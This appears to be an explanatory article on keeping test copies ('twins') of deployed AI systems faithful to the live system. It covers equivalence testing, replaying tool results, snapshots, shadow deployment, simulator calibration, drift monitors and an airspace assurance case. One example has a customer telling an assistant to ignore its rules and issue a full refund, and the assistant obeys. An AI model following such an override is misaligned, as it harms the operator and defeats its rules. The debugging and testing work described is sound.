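The engineers should decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish a match, since a small test will miss most differences. With enough data, even a difference too small to matter becomes significant. Rane called two accuracies equivalent only if the 95 per cent interval for their difference lay within one percentage point either way. If both of the shop's systems made 24 false promises in 118,000 turns, their true rates could still differ by about 12 per 100,000 in either direction.

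### Equal averages with opposite errors

Suppose half of the shop's refund requests come from new customers and half from regulars. The live assistant refuses 30 per cent of requests from new customers and 10 per cent from regulars, while the twin refuses 10 per cent from new customers and 30 per cent from regulars. Both refuse 20 per cent overall, so they appear to match perfectly if one compares only the averages. If 80 per cent of January's requests come from new customers, the live assistant will refuse 26 per cent of all requests, but the twin's forecast will be 14 per cent.

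Accuracy can hide errors in the same way. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that compressed models could keep their accuracy while many individual answers changed. *HiFA4* (2026) writes the change in accuracy as

(answers fixed − answers broken) / all answers

In Rane's tests, one converted image classifier fixed 102 of the original's errors but introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that a 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model answered only six fewer of 31,275 questions correctly, but gave worse answers to 436.

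Someone can adjust a faulty system until its average looks right. Karvonen and colleagues measured how improbable a model's tokens were on average, then changed the temperature of a 4-bit version until its average matched the original's. A test based on that average did little better than guessing, but their test with shared seeds still detected the difference.

Comparing the systems request by request, and separately for each important customer group, reveals such errors. Each group needs a large enough sample.

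### Conditions that ordinary traffic rarely contains

If a twin is wrong whenever a certain condition arises, but the condition arises in only one conversation in 1,000, the twin and the deployed system agree in 99.9 per cent of conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the condition.

In *Indolence Is Fatal*, Marquardt, Cleophas and Morgan (2021) showed the effect with a simulated production line and a digital copy of it. With the same random seed, the two gave identical results, and with different seeds they differed by about 1 per cent. The team then removed a worker from the line without updating the copy. The average queue at that stage of the line soon differed by up to 4.92 items. After the worker returned, the difference was no longer significant. The copy would have passed tests run before the absence or after the return, but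 it would have been wrong again the next time someone left.

Engineers therefore have to create the conditions that matter, such as a full queue, a slow database or a customer who returns after an hour. To detect small numerical differences, they can pick inputs for which the original model's top two answers score almost equally. Rane chose the 200 training images with the narrowest gaps. One converted model gave a different answer from the original on 51 of these, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Such images can expose the effects of rounding and compression, but they wouldn't reveal a missing memory or an out-of-date refund policy.

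### Swapping one component at a time

Once the engineers have found a real difference, they can replace the twin's components with the live system's one at a time, rerunning the same requests after each swap. They might start with the saved notes and the document index, then try the serving program, the number format and the chip. If copying the live assistant's notes reduces the mismatches to the noise floor, the notes are the likely cause. Rerunning a model on its own traffic, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4, similarly removes the effect of old conversations.

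Engineers also need to confirm that each swap took effect. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, a software library silently chose between kernels based on which other packages were installed. The team forced the choice and added counters to check that the intended kernel had run. Without such a check, an engineer could unknowingly compare a kernel with itself and conclude that the choice of kernel made no difference.

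Sometimes no single component is responsible for a mismatch. Rane took 8-bit image classifiers and restored one type of operation at a time to full precision. Restoring all types together repaired at least 95.7 per cent of the changed decisions, but the most that any single type repaired was 61 per cent, in the classifier ResNet 50. Some of these repairs were due to chance, because decisions near a tie can change back after almost any alteration. Repeating ResNet 50's 8-bit conversion with a different sample of images repaired 41 per cent without restoring any operation. Before blaming a component, engineers should check how many mismatches disappear when they only rebuild or restart the twin.

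## How can the gap be narrowed, and at what cost?

Once engineers know which component makes a twin behave differently, they can copy that component more closely. No single remedy deals with every cause.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin versions and settings | Differences due to updates | Server load, saved notes, unannounced changes by a provider | Delayed fixes, and storage for old software |
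| Record outside results and replay them | Changes in databases, documents and other services | Requests that the recording doesn't contain | Storage, and a second copy of private data |
| Take snapshots of state | Missing files and program memory | Data that outside services hold | Storage and short pauses |
| Use the production serving path | Differences in kernels, templates and routing rules | Random draws and changing load | Capacity that customers also need, and some risk to real accounts |
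| Shadow deployment | Old or filtered inputs | The effects of the twin's own actions | Up to twice the computing, and more access to private data |
| Test the live system continuously | Long delays before anyone notices a change | Failures that are rare or outside the tests | Computing, and test activity on a real service |

### Pinning versions

Pinning a component means fixing its exact version, so that an update can't replace it unnoticed. The shop could pin the assistant's model, serving software, prompt template and parser. If it pins only the twin, the twin will stop matching the live assistant as the assistant changes. The shop has to either pin both, which delays security fixes, or record every change to the live assistant and make the same change to the twin. Even then, the arithmetic varies with server load unless both systems use batch-invariant kernels or, if their chips differ,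 a kernel set like ReproFuse.

A customer of a hosted model can usually pin only its name. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that providers may change the weights behind an existing name without notice. OpenAI has offered a fingerprint of its system's set-up, which helps customers notice a change but doesn't let them undo it.

Model names are even less reliable when a company buys access through an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 model offerings from these resellers, and 11 failed a check meant to identify the underlying model. The shop's log could record the same wrong model name for every reply.

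### Replaying what the outside world returned

The shop can't hold its customers' orders fixed. *Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenters fix the tools' responses. If the twin decides differently in a live rerun, either the model or the database may be the cause, but a controlled replay rules out the database.

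Recording takes very little time. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per step. With a small real model that took about three seconds per call, they couldn't distinguish any slowdown from ordinary variation. But the storage figure comes from very short simulated conversations. In a long conversation, each call's input repeats everything so far, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the space needed unless the recorder stores repeated text only once.

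When engineers test a repair, some steps have to run live, as one of Chawla and Koul's six recorded failures shows. An agent asked to trade about $1,000 worth of shares read the figure as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them for about $190,000. The repair adds a limit to the trading tool. If the test replays the tool's recorded result, the repaired code never runs, so the bad sale appears whether or not the limit exists. Chawla and Koul instead replay the model's mistaken order and run the tool live, so the limit blocks the sale.

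They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools across all six cases, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests caught 51, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of those 141 had no effect that any test built from these recordings could detect. For example, a recording of a $190,000 sale can't show whether the tool correctly handles a sale exactly at its limit.

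Replay software also needs a rule for what to do when the twin departs from the recording. Chawla and Koul's program stops if the agent reaches a replayed step more or fewer times than before, but it can fail to detect steps that happen in a different order. In *NovaFabric*, any divergence ends a replay that uses recorded results. The recorder, however, logs its own failures by default and lets the agent continue. This protects customers from a broken recorder but can leave gaps in the record.

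A recording can also help find the decision that caused a failure. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay*, a customer tells the assistant to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The assistant looks up the order, decides to refund it, and calls the refund tool. The software goes back to each step in turn, has the model choose again many times, and lets every run continue to the end.

Making a new choice at an early, harmless step can also change the outcome, because the model then makes all the later choices again. The software therefore attributes the outcome to the last step at which a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference. Here, that step is the decision, not the tool call that followed from it. With 20 steps and 50 reruns of each, the engineers would pay for 1,000 partial runs. They would also need simulated tools, since real ones could issue 1,000 refunds.

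### Snapshots of files, memory and remote services

A recording has no result for a command that nobody ran, but a restored copy of the computer can run the command. Engineers can restore the computer from a snapshot, which saves its state at one moment. The snapshot has to include both the files and the memory of running programs. If engineers restore only the files, a program that is still running may act on text that is no longer on the disk.

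*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) made such snapshots faster by saving only what had changed since the last one. In the paper's coding tasks, an average step changed about 12 per cent of the program's memory and 0.005 per cent of the files. Saving a snapshot took about 11 milliseconds, all while the agent was waiting for its model, and restoring one took about 2 milliseconds. Two existing systems based on virtual machines took 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore.

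The shop can't take a snapshot of its payment provider's computers. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with remote services by recording how to undo each change. If an agent overwrites a row in a remote database, the software keeps the old values and writes them back when someone returns to an earlier snapshot. In tests on system and database administration, managing state this way made tasks take 1 to 3 per cent longer. It works only where an undo action exists, so it can't reverse the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

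### Using the live servers

The most direct way to match the live system's computing set-up is to use it. If the twin's requests go through the same router, templates and servers as customers' requests, they run on the same kernels and can run into the same faults, such as Anthropic's misrouting in 2025. The twin still gets its own batches and random draws. It also competes with customers for capacity. The shop could reduce this competition by running the twin at night, but the server would then be less busy than it was during the conversations under study.

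Some companies already have a spare copy of their whole service. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes blue-green deployment, in which one of two identical production environments serves users while engineers prepare the other for an update. The second environment can host a twin with the right hardware and software, but its batches will usually be smaller because it has no customers.

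### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the twin receives live traffic at the same time as the deployed system, and the operator logs the twin's outputs without using them. The twin gets today's requests, including new kinds that last month's log doesn't contain. Processing every request twice roughly doubles the cost of running the model. Shadow deployment also gives a second system access to private conversations, and if the shop has promised not to store a chat, the twin mustn't store it either.

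Shadow deployment works well for checking predictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that used data available at the start of September 2022 to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. The existing process for distributing rental assistance continued unchanged. By the end of August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. This test compared the model's predictions with events that hadn't yet happened when it made them. It couldn't show whether rental assistance would have kept those people housed, so the team planned a randomised trial.

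The shop's twin faces the same limit, because customers respond only to the live assistant. The engineers can put the live assistant's reply into the twin's history before each new message, which keeps the conversation coherent but tests only one reply at a time. The twin can also behave differently if the live assistant issues a refund just before the twin looks up the order. The twin then sees that the order has already been refunded and refuses the request. To avoid this, the twin needs the recorded result of the original lookup.

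*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests estimating the effects of actions that the live system ignored:

Δ = Ĉ(s, a_shadow) − Ĉ(s, a_live)

Here s is the situation, the two a's are the actions of the shadow and live systems, and Ĉ is a program's estimate of what an action will cost. If the twin grants a refund at an estimated cost of £12 and the live system refuses it at an estimated £9, Δ is £3 and the twin's choice looks worse. Nobody observes what the twin's choice would have cost, so Δ is only as accurate as Ĉ, which may itself come from a twin.

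To see real effects, the operator has to let the new system act. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual next step, a canary release, in which a small share of users get the new version. If the shop sends the new version 1 per cent of 1,000 daily refund requests, ten customers a day are exposed to its possible mistakes. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would appear only about once in 100 days.

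### Fitting a twin to live measurements

Engineers can't duplicate a mobile network's radio waves and moving phones, so they have to simulate them and calibrate the simulator by adjusting it until its output matches measurements. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of this kind, built to vet actions by third-party control programs, such as switching off a lightly used transmitter to save energy. The network's own confirmations weren't enough, because in one open-source 5G system the base station could return a success message for a command it had never carried out.

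OpenTwin first estimates the simulator's settings from live measurements, using a model trained on 300 simulated runs with known settings. It then corrects the simulator's output as new measurements arrive. One of its two correction methods assumes that

measurement ≈ α × simulated value + β

and keeps updating α and β. If the simulator gives 80 and 100 where the network measured 90 and 110, then α is 1 and β is 10.

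With the estimated settings alone, the median error was between 14.4 and 34.9 per cent, depending on the size of the network. The correction reduced it to between 2.7 and 6.5 per cent. At five of the seven sizes, the remaining error was no larger than the difference between two runs of the simulator with the same settings and different random seeds. At the other two, it exceeded that difference by no more than a percentage point. These tests used simulated radio links, not a commercial network.

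A twin can match the network this closely and still have the wrong settings. When Zhang and colleagues searched for better settings, the error before correction fell from 18.9 to 10.3 per cent, but only about four of the 11 numerical settings moved towards their true values, while the rest moved away. Many combinations of settings produce the same measurements, and some settings don't affect the measurements at all. The estimate of the buffer size, which limits how much data can wait in a queue, was wrong by 147 per cent on average, because the queues never came close to filling up. A twin with far too small a buffer could match the network perfectly until a new policy made the queues longer, and then wrongly predict lost data.

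The shop could make the same mistake with response times. Suppose its assistant takes six seconds to reply. One twin splits this into two seconds of waiting and four of computing, while another splits it into four of waiting and two of computing. Both match the measured total. If the shop buys chips that halve the computing time, the first twin predicts replies in four seconds and the second in five. The shop can find out which twin is right by measuring the waiting time separately, but not by taking more measurements of the total.

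OpenTwin doesn't assume that its settings are correct when it vets an action. It draws a range around each predicted outcome, based on how far earlier predictions missed, and allows the action only if the whole range is safe. After each decision, the width q of the range changes to

max(0, q + γ(m − α))

where m is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, α is now the miss rate the operator will accept, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1, a miss widens the range by 0.9γ and a hit narrows it by 0.1γ, so over time about one outcome in ten falls outside. That is a long-run average. In short tests with changing traffic, the range contained the outcome 84 to 85 per cent of the time instead of 90. The formula also can't guarantee that the first use of an unfamiliar kind of action will be safe.

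This caution makes OpenTwin reject many safe actions. In one set of tests with α = 0.3, it allowed 47 per cent of the safe actions and achieved 40 per cent of the energy savings possible with perfect foresight. Each check takes microseconds because it uses a quick approximation. Fully simulating eight seconds of a small network's operation took about two minutes, too long for a decision due within a second.

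### Noticing when a twin has stopped matching

Even a well-calibrated twin goes out of date. The shop could send the same test requests to the live assistant every hour and compare the results with earlier ones. This could reveal a change in the assistant before the engineers relied on an outdated twin. The tests have to use accounts that can't trigger real payments, and those accounts may have different settings from customers' accounts.

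Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each hourly test has a 5 per cent chance of one, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71 per cent. Zhang and colleagues accumulate evidence across checks in a way that limits the total risk of a false alarm. In simulations where nothing had changed, a standard test repeated at every step raised a false alarm in 51 per cent of runs of 5,000 measurements, compared with 2.3 per cent for OpenTwin's test.

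After noticing a mismatch, an operator needs something other than the twin to rely on. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, studied two control programs that ask for different transmission power at the same mobile mast. A twin predicts a score for each possible compromise, based on data speed and energy use. The software normally picks the compromise with the best prediction, then compares the predicted score with the real one. It keeps a running average of the error:

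ε_t = 0.7 ε_(t−1) + 0.3 e_t

Here e_t is the latest error. When the average reaches 1, the software stops following the twin and uses the action that has worked best on the live network so far. If the error jumps from 0 and stays at its new level, the switch comes after two steps for an error of 2 and after six for an error of 1.2. A constant error of 0.9 never triggers the switch.

In the hardest test, the twin modelled neighbouring masts as transmitting at ten times their real power. Software that always relied on the twin scored an average of 11.19 points below the best possible action. With the monitor, the average shortfall was 0.55 points. Data speed was about 64 megabits per second with the monitor and 53 without it.

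The test was easier than real use would be. The twin and the "live" network were the same simulator with one number changed, and the twin was accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the software time to find a good fallback. Almohammedi and colleagues also chose the threshold of 1 by trying five values on the same runs they reported. The monitor measures errors only for actions that the software takes. While the fallback is in use, the twin may predict the results of that action well and be put back in control, even though it is still wrong about the action it would recommend.

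### The case for a twin of UK airspace

A written assurance case sets out what evidence would justify relying on a twin. Keane, Pepper and colleagues are preparing one for a twin of the UK airspace that aircraft cross between airports (*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, 2026). The twin is used to train and test AI air traffic controllers. It comes from a project by The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider.

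The case divides one broad claim, that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, into 11 smaller claims. It groups these under four questions:

- Do the collected data match the real world?
- Does the virtual airspace replay those data correctly?
- Do predicted flight paths match the replay?
- Do AI controllers exchange the right information with the twin, and can people assess their decisions?

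This order helps engineers locate errors. Suppose the data record an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now". The simulated aircraft would descend too early, and engineers might blame the flight predictor when the fault is in the data. The virtual airspace also adds errors. It updates positions every six seconds, and an airliner flying at 450 knots covers about 1.4 kilometres in that time. It doesn't yet support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed.

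The team also plans to run the twin in shadow mode on live data. The software would warn users when data arrived late or when traffic moved outside the conditions the twin covers, and an AI controller might then hand back control. Comparing predictions with real flights would provide a further check, but only after the aircraft had flown. Keane and colleagues call this kind of validation a lagging indicator.

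They don't yet claim that the twin meets the standard. For some comparisons, such as the spread of predicted speeds during descent, they haven't set a fixed limit beyond which the twin fails. The case covers accuracy and fidelity but not safety, which any use in live air traffic control would also require. They also leave open whether anyone can assess the twin separately from each AI controller, since the two together may behave in ways that neither does alone.

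### Should a twin always give the same answer?

Several of these remedies are meant to make a twin repeatable. Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output shouldn't be the default goal for language models, because a single answer hides the range of answers a model can give. They report that tests using one deterministic answer per prompt underestimate rare but dangerous behaviour. They prefer to aim for stable probabilities and stable meaning, but accept that exact repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

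One answer isn't enough to measure risk. Suppose the assistant makes a false promise in 2 per cent of randomly sampled replies to a certain message. Greedy decoding may never produce it, while 100 random samples have an 87 per cent chance of containing it.

But this is an argument for random sampling, not for leaving rounding differences in place. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4, sampling at temperature 1 produces a refusal 40 per cent of the time. At temperature 0, rounding differences would almost never produce one, because they change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. The variation they cause is so limited that it is a poor guide to the range of the model's behaviour.

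Engineers can have both variety and exact reruns if they use batch-invariant kernels and record the random seeds. They could run the twin with 100 seeds, find that the 37th produces a false promise, and rerun that one exactly while looking for the cause. After a repair, they would know that any change in the reply with that seed came from the repair, not chance. They would still have to run many other seeds to find out whether false promises had become rarer overall.

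Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes an attack reliably repeatable once found. This is a reason to keep the live system's seeds secret and vary them between requests, though engineers can still record them.

The remaining objection to batch-invariant kernels is that they are slower. Using them only on the twin would avoid delays for customers. Engineers could still reproduce the twin's own failures, but not a refusal that a real customer received.
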